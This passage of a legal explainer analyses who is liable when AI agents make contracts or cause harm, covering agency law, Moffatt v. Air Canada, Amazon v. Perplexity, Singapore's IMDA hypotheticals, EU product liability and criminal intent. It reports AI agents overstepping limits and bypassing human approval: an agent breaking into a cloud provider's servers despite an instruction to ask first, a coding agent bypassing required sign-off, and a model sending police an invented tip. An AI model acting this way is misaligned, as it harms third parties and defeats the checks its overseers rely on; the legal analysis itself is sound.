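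The boiler order falls under the second rule, so the user can't deny the contract just because no human spoke for them. But the rule provides only that a contract *may* exist. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, upholds contracts made by electronic agents only if the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind. Neither statute settles whether ordering a boiler was the user's act when the user had asked only for a repair.

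That question was easier to answer for older programs. A company that sets its system to reorder paper when fewer than 20 boxes remain has chosen the product and the trigger, and usually the supplier. A language model may choose all of these and negotiate the price. UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool that works within preset programming, and its user as generally responsible for the results. They add that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and that courts could then adapt the definition of an electronic agent. They don't explain who should bear the loss when such a program does something its user didn't expect.

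In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading program made cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate after a glitch. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the court looked at what the programmer had intended, which made sense because the program did exactly what it was coded to do. That approach is harder to apply to the plumber-booking agent, because nobody who built it had any intention about boilers. The nearest relevant intention is the user's, which was to get a repair.

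Section 10 of UETA protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website that has no confirmation page. That person must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. Future of Privacy Forum reads the section more broadly than its wording, as allowing users to avoid purchases by their own agents if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error.

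The boiler user probably can't use this rule, because the plumber had no electronic agent and the user's own software made the mistake. The rule fits much better when a customer mistypes a quantity to a shop's AI assistant, because the assistant is the shop's electronic agent. The shop can't remove the customer's protection in its terms.

### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

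The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, describes when one person's acts bind another. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply three of the Restatement's doctrines to AI agents.

A principal gives an agent actual authority by expressly or implicitly permitting it to act. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's command or permission settings could give express authority, and that repeatedly letting an agent do a certain kind of task could give implied authority. An instruction to pay a plumber's deposit, for example, gives neither express nor implied authority to order a boiler.

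Apparent authority must come from something the principal said or did, so the plumber can't rely only on the agent's word over the phone that the user wants a boiler. He would have a better argument if the user had already paid for two small repairs that the same agent booked, although those would be weak evidence of permission to spend $4,000. A business that puts an agent on its website gives customers a much clearer sign that the agent has authority. Apparent authority is therefore likely to help consumers who deal with a company's agent more than merchants who deal with a consumer's agent.

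A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the user comes home, finds the boiler half installed and tells the plumber to finish, the user has to pay for it. Ratification generally requires knowing the important facts, so a user who was away and heard nothing has not ratified the order.

### Can software be an agent in the legal sense?

All three doctrines assume a relationship between two persons. A legal agent consents to act for the principal and owes duties that a court can enforce. Software can't do either. Under an official comment in the Restatement, published in 2006, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent. The comment treats the program as an instrument of the person using it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected.

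Courts could still borrow the tests of agency law without treating software as a person. It makes sense to ask what the user permitted and what the plumber reasonably believed, whether a person or software made the call. Alternatively, a court could follow the comment and treat the agent's words as the user's own, which can give a different result.

| What happens | Tests borrowed from agency law | Agent as the user's instrument |
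|---|---|---|
| The agent books a repair with an $80 deposit | The user is bound | The user is bound |
| The agent orders a $4,000 boiler from a plumber new to the user | The user is probably not bound | The user is probably bound if the order seemed genuine |
| The agent offers $40,000 for the same boiler | The user is probably not bound | The user is probably not bound, because the plumber should have noticed the mistake |
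| The user learns about the $4,000 order and keeps the boiler | The user is bound | The user is bound |

Treating the agent as an instrument is harsher on users, but contract law still protects them from some bad deals. People usually can't enforce a deal if they knew, or had reason to know, that the other side was making a serious mistake. The customer who ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 from Andon Labs' vending agent would have a poor case under either approach.

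The main argument for the harsher approach is that someone has to bear the loss. A human assistant who orders a boiler without authority is normally liable to the plumber. Software can't pay him, so if the user isn't liable, the plumber bears the loss. Unlike the plumber, the user chose the agent and could have limited what it did. But the plumber could easily protect himself by asking the user to confirm a $4,000 order in person, which he might reasonably do anyway.

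A company that supplies an AI agent can itself be a legal agent, because a company is a legal person. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, acted as an agent of the employers using it. The case concerns employment law and does not make the software a legal agent, but it suggests that a provider of AI agents could owe legal duties to people who delegate decisions to it.

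### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. But the page linked in its answer ruled out applications after travel.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction on 17 November. An airline employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. After months of emails, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

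In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline's chatbot was part of its website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from the chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and said it implied that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". That phrase is Rivers's, although The Business Times attributes it to the airline.

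Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them. It had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages appear to be $20 too low because two of the decision's totals contain addition errors. Its itemised fares give a difference of $670.88.

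The ruling is sensible but narrow. It doesn't bind other courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, so it may not have been a language model. More importantly, the tribunal decided that the airline had given careless advice, not that the chatbot had made a contract. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully might win a similar case, but care would be no defence if the chatbot's promise were part of a contract.

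Moffatt also bought the tickets himself. In the boiler case, an agent makes the purchase, and it belongs to the customer, not the seller. A company's responsibility for information on its own website doesn't settle what a consumer owes when their agent orders something they never wanted.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website's owner may object to an agent even when the agent has its user's full permission. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and that the browser on the user's computer, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

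Amazon (2025) claimed in a letter to Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity had agreed to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms, but had then changed course. Perplexity also declined to have its assistant, Comet, identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

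A federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026, reasoning that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which allowed Facebook to revoke a company's access even though users had shared their login details with it. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to destroy data obtained through them, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

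On appeal, Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for the assistant's actions because its servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the store. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in a user's address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August and cancelled the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". The user had accessed Amazon with that tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had done so.

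The appeals court therefore didn't need to decide whether a user's consent can replace a website's. It treated *Power Ventures* as different because that case was mainly about authorisation, and the court there had assumed that the company accessed Facebook. If Perplexity's own servers had logged in to Amazon, the March reasoning might still apply.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the trial judge had dismissed part of the amended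 suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Neither ruling is a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law.

Amazon can also use contract law. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its user terms. Ropes & Gray points to an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ. hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn pages was not unauthorised access under the CFAA, but a trial court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, asks how a victory for Perplexity affects its users. Someone who sends an agent into a shop that bans them may be breaking their own contract with the shop.

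The Ninth Circuit's reasoning resembles the instrument approach, because the court treated what the assistant did in the browser as the user's action. Merchants could argue that an agent's click on "I agree" is also the user's. But the court limited its decision to access under the anti-hacking laws and expressly declined to set general rules for AI agents.

### Terms the user never saw

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Get me one month of a streaming service that has this film." The agent chooses a service that costs $1 for the first month, then $30 a month until the user cancels. It ticks a box accepting the terms, which include an arbitration clause sending disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The user watches the film and, six months later, finds five charges of $30.

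US courts generally enforce online terms if the page gave reasonably clear notice of them and the customer clearly agreed, even if the customer didn't read them. Here, though, only software processed the notice. The streaming company could argue that section 14 allows a contract without human review and that the agent's click was the user's. It could add that agency law generally treats a principal as knowing what an agent learns while doing its job.

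The user could reply that section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, which requires fair notice to a person, and that text in a model's input does not give that notice. Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* warns that platforms may be unable to hold users to terms that an agent accepted. Frankfurt Kurnit considers the question unsettled.

The arbitration clause seems more likely than the renewal to bind the user. Few streaming services let anyone subscribe without accepting standard terms, so an instruction to subscribe probably implies permission to accept them, as it would for a human assistant. But the user asked for only one month, so under agency law the agent had no actual authority to agree to a renewal. Apparent authority also fits poorly if the company thought the customer had clicked in person. If the agent is only a tool, the user is in the same position as someone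 who subscribed in person and overlooked the price after the first month.

Subscription law might still help the consumer. The federal Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers to disclose renewal terms clearly, get the consumer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A click by software is doubtful proof that the consumer was informed. But the seller may have had no way to tell that software was clicking, and could reasonably argue in its defence that the page would have informed a human customer.

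If the user sues over the $150, the company will probably ask the court to send the dispute to arbitration. The court would normally decide first whether the user had agreed to the contract containing the arbitration clause. The user's case is weaker if they notice the charges and keep watching, because that looks like ratification. A principal normally can't ratify only the convenient part of a deal, such as the $1 month, and reject the rest. A user who objects should cancel at once and tell the company why.

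Fenwick recommends that agents pause to show users the terms before accepting them, or at least save the terms and show them afterwards. A short notice that the price rises to $30 next month would be more useful than 20 pages of terms, and a user who saw it only after the agent signed up would still have weeks to cancel before the first $30 charge. Agents could also identify themselves to websites so that companies can send their terms to the human customer. That would make consent easier to prove but also make agents easier to block.

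## Who is liable when an agent harms a third party?

A plumber who takes an agent's order can argue that he has a contract, but people whose data an agent leaks usually can't, because they never dealt with the agent or its owner. They have to rely on tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause outside a contract.

Courts have decided few such claims about language-model agents, so lawyers mostly reason from invented cases. One of the most detailed comes from Singapore, where the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives between March and May 2026. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, who did not speak for their employers. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises the group's discussions of Singapore's private law and makes no policy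 recommendations.

### The midnight booking

In the example, Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a computer by clicking and typing. Alice gives it a link to a document containing her name, phone number and card details. A cloud company, Z, stores the document. Each time Alice gives the agent a new task, she tells it to ask her before taking any high-impact action, such as making a purchase or using sensitive data she hasn't already authorised.

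Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent can't open the document. It breaks into Z's servers, although Z has industry-standard security. The break-in lengthens the outage, which costs Z money, and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent describes the break-in as high-impact and notes that it would normally ask Alice, but adds that she is asleep and the class may fill up.

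The example is extreme but plausible. Claude Mythos Preview broke into a university's server after a public tool returned an error. IMDA also describes a real case in which a coding agent needed approval from a company's head of engineering to release a bug fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent bypassed the approval requirement.

Z may have a contract claim against Alice. It stores her document, so the two probably have a contract, and hosting contracts commonly prohibit break-ins. If a court treated the agent as Alice's tool, Z could argue that she broke those terms. The other customers lack this claim because they have no contract with Alice or Y.

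### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a type of harm that was reasonably foreseeable. In Singapore, the duty also requires proximity, meaning a close enough relationship between the victim and the defendant, and courts can refuse to recognise a duty for policy reasons.

The claims against Y and the developer could fail at the start for lack of proximity. The group generally agreed that either company's carelessness could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. But neither company had any particular relationship with them, and a duty to everyone an agent might reach would be a duty to the whole world. In favor of a duty, these companies intend their products for large-scale use, and people already expect them to fix security flaws. Some members argued that a company with more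 control over an agent should have the agent's potential victims in mind. That argument is strongest against Y if it runs the agent on its own servers and can change or stop it at any time.

American victims would face a different obstacle, because US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Gabison and Xian cite the rule that people ordinarily owe a duty of care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but leaked documents and lost revenue are not physical harm.

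If a court recognises a duty, it has to decide what reasonable care required. The middle column of the table is based mainly on IMDA's list of what each party controls.

| Defendant | What reasonable care might require | Evidence the victims would need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclosing how reliably it does so | Safety tests, training records, reports of earlier break-ins |
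| Agent provider (Y) | Testing the finished agent; building in human approval; disclosing remaining risks | Test results, Y's own instructions to the model, logs of tool calls |
| Deployer | Choosing suitable tasks; limiting access; monitoring the agent | Permission settings, logs, staff policies |
| User (Alice) | Giving clear instructions; responding to approval requests | Her instructions and the agent's messages to her |

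The company that supplied the browser controls is hard to fault, because its software carried out the model's clicks correctly. The company might be liable if the agent used a website that it knew was harmful and could have blocked.

Y is more exposed to liability. If the approval requirement appeared only in Alice's written instruction, Y left the model to decide when to request approval, although ordinary software could have enforced the requirement. But software can detect a purchase more easily than a break-in, which may look like a series of normal web requests, so the victims would need to show that a workable check existed.

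Alice was probably not negligent. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and she took more precautions than many people would. Requiring her to watch the agent at midnight would defeat the purpose of having one. A user who had told the agent to get a place "whatever it takes" would be in a weaker position. EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reports that Singapore's cyber and digital agencies warned in November that users may be liable for their agents' actions, depending on the circumstances.

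If Alice's employer, a small events company, had given the agent to its staff, the company would be a separate deployer. Gabison and Xian note that US law requires anyone who appoints an agent to select it carefully and supervise it. A shop that employs a known heavy drinker to make deliveries can be liable if he assaults a customer at the customer's home. By analogy, the events company should find out whether an agent has a record of getting around restrictions before connecting it to company accounts.

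Gabison and Xian argue that the supervision an agent needs depends on its task, so an agent needs more when it designs a public library and orders the materials than when it books a holiday. In the class booking, the task was trivial, but the agent could reach other people's systems, and that access was a better guide to the risk than the task.

Z could recover less if its own security had been poor. If a court put 20% of the fault on Z, a $500,000 claim would shrink to $400,000. Z's customers might also sue it for failing to protect their documents.

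#### Could anyone have foreseen a break-in?

Victims must show that the type of harm was foreseeable, but not the way it happened. IMDA cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case about a boy who knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that workers had left unattended. The boy won because burns are a foreseeable result of leaving lamps unattended, even though nobody could have expected the explosion that burned him. Similarly, a company whose trading agent causes losses by stealing from other users can't escape liability just because it expected losses only from bad trades.

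The result for Z depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Financial loss from an agent's errors is foreseeable, but a data breach at a cloud company is a less obvious risk of an assistant that makes restaurant bookings. Some members argued that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so companies and users accept that risk when they build or use them. Taken literally, this argument would make every kind of harm foreseeable, and the group recognised that a court would still need to identify a particular type of harm.

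In the months after the group finished its discussions in May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' real systems. A developer that releases an agent after those disclosures will have more trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen a break-in.

#### Proving the cause

The victims must also show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm. Alice can cite the agent's written reasoning, in which the agent mentioned her instruction and then disregarded it, as evidence that a better instruction would probably have made no difference. But such reasoning is not reliable evidence of what caused the action.

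To prove a fault in the model itself, the victims might have to examine training data and proprietary code that the developer wants to keep secret. Some members doubted that anyone could pinpoint the fault even then, since nobody can say exactly how much training data is enough. Others replied that courts often handle difficult evidence and could adapt.

A US court might help the victims by inferring carelessness from the accident itself. Gabison and Xian warn that if courts do this whenever a system is too opaque to examine, negligence becomes strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. But courts usually draw this inference only when the accident would not normally happen without carelessness. The Singapore group thought this accident could have happened even if everyone had been careful. If so, a negligence claim fails, and Z and its customers bear their own losses.

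### Can an agent's owner be liable like an employer?

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that an employee wrongfully causes on the job, even if the employer was careful. In an example from Gabison and Xian, a taxi driver breaks a pedestrian's leg while carrying a passenger, and the pedestrian sues both the driver and the taxi company. The rule makes sense because the company profits from the trips, can train its drivers, and can absorb the cost more easily than the driver or the pedestrian.

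These reasons apply mostly to a business that deploys an agent, and less to Alice, who makes no profit and can't retrain the model. There is also a technical problem, because vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's legal wrong, and software cannot commit a legal wrong. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human assistant would have been liable for the same act. A human assistant who broke into Z's servers would have been liable.

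Employers generally don't have to pay for harm an employee causes while pursuing private interests, such as a taxi driver's detour to visit a friend. That exception would rarely help an agent's owner, because an AI agent normally has no private interests to pursue. The break-in, for example, was meant to get Alice her class. So the owner's liability could be wider than an employer's. The exception might still apply if an attacker had taken over the agent through prompt injection.

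A client who hires an independent contractor is usually not vicariously liable for the contractor's wrongs. To tell a contractor from an employee, courts look at the contract and at who controls the work. Gabison and Xian mostly assume that the principal has enough control for vicarious liability, but Alice's liability depends heavily on whether she does. If Y hosts the agent and determines how it works, Alice resembles the client of a booking service and Y the employer. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home and sets every permission looks much more like an employer.

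Gabison and Xian base their analysis on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study how people delegate work to others who have different information or interests. Employers can monitor staff, pay bonuses and dismiss people who do badly, and employees can be sued personally. None of this works on a language model, so legal penalties can influence only the people and companies around it. Gabison and Xian cite a theory that liability should fall on whoever could prevent the accident most cheaply, but note that agent providers cannot anticipate every way customers will use an agent. They wrote in 2025, before companies had deployed agents widely, and relied largely on hypothetical cases and summaries of US law.

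In one of those cases, Peter hires a delivery company to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. The company's agent books an airline and a drone service, which use agents of their own, and the drone drops the cake on a woman named Victoria. She could sue Peter and all three companies. If the court can't tell how much each contributed to the harm, it may make the liable parties jointly and severally responsible, so she can collect the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves.

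### Mobley v. Workday

Under vicarious liability, a customer is liable for what its agent does. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the case about applicant-screening software, the claim is instead against the supplier, Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and was rejected every time. US discrimination laws cover employers' agents as well as employers.

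The judge let Mobley's claims of unintentional discrimination proceed in July 2024. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decision and did not just mechanically apply the employers' criteria. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday discriminated.

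The case would help Z only by analogy, because negligence law has no equivalent of the rule that covers an employer's agents. IMDA cites the case in an annex while asking whether a company that sells an agent acts for its customers or only follows their instructions. The case's reasoning is awkward for companies that advertise agents as replacements for staff, because the more judgement the software exercises, the harder it is for them to claim that they sold only a tool. Perplexity successfully made that claim about its shopping assistant on appeal, but in a case about anti-hacking laws.

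### California's rule against blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which it added to the code, anyone who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff."

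If Z sued under Californian law, neither Y nor the developer nor Alice, who used the agent, could argue in defence that the agent acted on its own. Z would still have to prove its case, and the law expressly allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was partly at fault. Y could argue that it tested the agent properly, that a break-in was unforeseeable or that Z's security was inadequate.

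The argument that AB 316 bans can be close to the ones it permits. Defendants cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but they may be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The ban probably matters most for causation. When an independent person commits a crime, courts sometimes hold that the crime breaks the link between someone else's earlier careless act and the harm. AB 316 should stop defendants from arguing that an AI agent's actions break the link in the same way.

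TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. Legislators added a clarification in September 2025. In *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won with the banned defence. The committee cites Air Canada's argument in *Moffatt* as an attempt to use that defence, but it relies on a news report that attributes the tribunal's words to the airline.

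Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* more accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't give victims access to logs or make anyone liable without fault.

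### Is an agent a product?

Product liability can spare victims from having to prove negligence. In the United States, they generally have to show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them. Whether software counts as a product or a service depends on the facts, according to Gabison and Xian, and claims over a service normally require proof of negligence.

If an agent is a product, US law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design in a single item or batch, so it doesn't fit an agent that matches its design. A design defect fits better, but the victims usually have to identify a safer, practical and affordable alternative, such as an agent that can send requests only to systems it has permission to use. An inadequate warning can also be a defect. Y warned Alice that the agent might act unexpectedly, which was too vague to help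 her prevent a break-in and did nothing to protect Z.

Singapore's strict liability rules for products are narrow and don't cover losses caused by AI. Some members of the IMDA group suggested borrowing from *Rylands v Fletcher*, a 19th-century English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. The case made landowners liable, even without fault, when something dangerous escapes from their land. Other members hesitated to class agents as dangerous things, and the comparison is weak for an assistant that mostly books restaurants.

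#### The EU's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), defines software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrects. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

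Only people, not companies, can get compensation under the Directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. According to an explanatory passage, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
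|---|---|
| Z's lost revenue | No, Z is a company |
| Leaked documents and the identity theft that follows | Probably not, because it is a privacy breach that led to financial loss |
| Family photos that the agent deletes, with no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| The same photos, restored free from a backup | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
| A freelancer's client files | No, the data are for work |
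| A burn after an agent turns on an oven by mistake | Yes, including medical bills and lost income |
| A $900 flight that the user didn't want | No, the loss is purely financial |

The Directive treats the agent as a product, but it covers almost none of the harm in the Singapore example. The victims of the leak may have separate claims under EU data protection law, which the Directive leaves in place.

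#### When one company wraps another's model

Suppose the break-in also destroyed a stranger's only copies of his family photos. He could claim against Y as the agent's manufacturer. Y is responsible for defects in components it chose to integrate, including the model, so he doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in Y's software.

He could also claim against the developer if its model was defective and made the agent defective. If both companies are liable, he can collect the full amount from either. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of Y's agent or from Y's instructions. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is liable too.

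Alice is not liable under the Directive because she only used the agent. Her employer would not be liable either if it only bought and used the product. But a business counts as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's agent without the original manufacturer's involvement and then supplies it to others.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may exempt a project like OpenClaw. A company that builds OpenClaw into a paid assistant can be liable for defects in the free code, while the people who wrote that code are not.

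#### Defects and proof

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its security and any ability it has to learn after release. The European Union states that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, and that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Y's notice that its agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" would therefore be a poor defence.

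The owner of the photos must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive eases this burden. Once he presents a plausible case, a court can order Y to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the agent was defective if Y refuses, or if the owner proves that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Breaking into a server to book a class looks like an obvious malfunction.

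If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. Y can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect. This defence may become harder to use as companies publish more about agents that work around restrictions.

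The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims with fault-based claims such as negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's proven fault caused an AI system's output. It could also have helped victims recover losses that the product rules exclude, if national law recognised those losses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Z and the victims of the leak would therefore have to bring negligence claims under each country's own rules.

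### What companies' terms can shift

The developer, Y and Alice can agree in advance who bears a loss. Commercial software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the past year. Many also include an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the other side for certain claims. The stronger party usually gets the better terms. IMDA notes that if every company disclaims responsibility to the next, most of the risk ends up with the end user. Y's terms already make Alice responsible for whatever the agent does. Some countries, including Singapore, limit such disclaimers.

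Suppose Y paid the developer $40,000 last year and a court orders Y to pay Z $500,000. If the developer's liability is capped at those fees, Y could recover only $40,000 from the developer, even if the developer's model was entirely at fault.

Y's remaining loss: $500,000 − $40,000 = $460,000

If Z instead sues the developer directly and wins, the developer owes Z the full $500,000, because Z never agreed to the cap. If Y had also promised to indemnify the developer, the developer could demand the money from Y.

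Terms can still affect a stranger's claim indirectly. Suppose the developer warned Y that the model sometimes gets around approval steps. The developer could cite the warning as evidence that it took reasonable care, and Z could cite it to argue that Y knew about the risk and should have built a stronger check.

The EU Directive goes further and bars manufacturers from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person by contract. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. For example, a larger manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a small company when it released the component.

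### When the defendant has no money

Winning in court doesn't help a victim much if the defendant can't pay. A home user may have few savings, and a free project run by volunteers may have no company behind it to sue. If a business deploys the agent through a limited company, victims can usually claim only that company's assets, not its owners'.

Suppose a court awards $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to Alice's employer, 25% to Y and 15% to the developer. The employer has only $50,000. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victims collect:

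$50,000 + $250,000 + $150,000 = $450,000

Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the whole $1 million, because Y and the developer would have to cover the missing $550,000. Many US states have restricted this rule, so the result may depend on where the victims sue. Even where it applies, it helps only if a solvent company is also liable. If only the employer was negligent, the victims receive $50,000, however rich the developer is.

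An indemnity, Y's promise to reimburse the developer, is also worthless once Y is bankrupt, so a developer that sells to many small companies may bear losses that its terms were supposed to pass on to them.

When no one is liable under the EU Directive, or the liable companies are insolvent, member states may, but don't have to, use compensation schemes, preferably ones not funded with public money. A scheme for defective products would not cover losses that the Directive excludes, such as Z's lost revenue.

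## Can anyone be prosecuted for what an agent did unasked?

A company that can't afford to compensate its agent's victims can still be prosecuted, and its managers can go to prison. But while carelessness is often enough for damages in a civil court, most serious crimes require both a harmful act and a guilty state of mind. When an agent breaks into a server that nobody told it to enter, the act is easy to identify, but it may be that no person knew about it.

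Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) argues that under existing law, people who use a tool are responsible for what it does. That principle may make the break-in the user's act, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what the user knew or wanted.

Many US states, including Pennsylvania, recognise four guilty states of mind. Alice, whose assistant broke into a cloud company's servers to book her a class, acted with intent if she wanted it to break in, and with knowledge if she was practically certain that it would. She was reckless if she was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of a break-in and carried on anyway. She was criminally negligent if she should have noticed that risk and her failure to do so was a gross departure from reasonable care. Alice told her assistant to ask before doing anything drastic, so probably none of these describes her.

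### What "knowingly" and "intentionally" exclude

Section 4906 of Pennsylvania's Crimes Code prohibits knowingly giving the police false information to implicate someone else, reporting an incident that one knows did not happen, and pretending to have information about an incident when one knows one has none. The last offence, which carries up to a year in prison, fits the Philadelphia tip best, because the tip concerned a real murder but came from an invented witness.

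Anthropic says, however, that it found the tip only 72 days after the model sent it. If nobody there knew about it earlier, nobody committed the offence, because the required state of mind has to exist when the act takes place. An employee who had read the invented statement and let the model submit it would be in a much worse position.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, has a similar limit. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information, or who knowingly sends a program or command and so intentionally causes damage. Another part covers reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. A person who carelessly gives an agent too much freedom therefore commits none of these offences, whatever damage the agent causes.

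The Justice Department's charging policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes this requirement but attributes it to the law itself. The policy does not bind judges, and a later administration could change it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act charge for such incidents under the present statute.

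### How the facts change the answer

The table applies both laws to an agent that sends the police an invented tip or breaks into a server.

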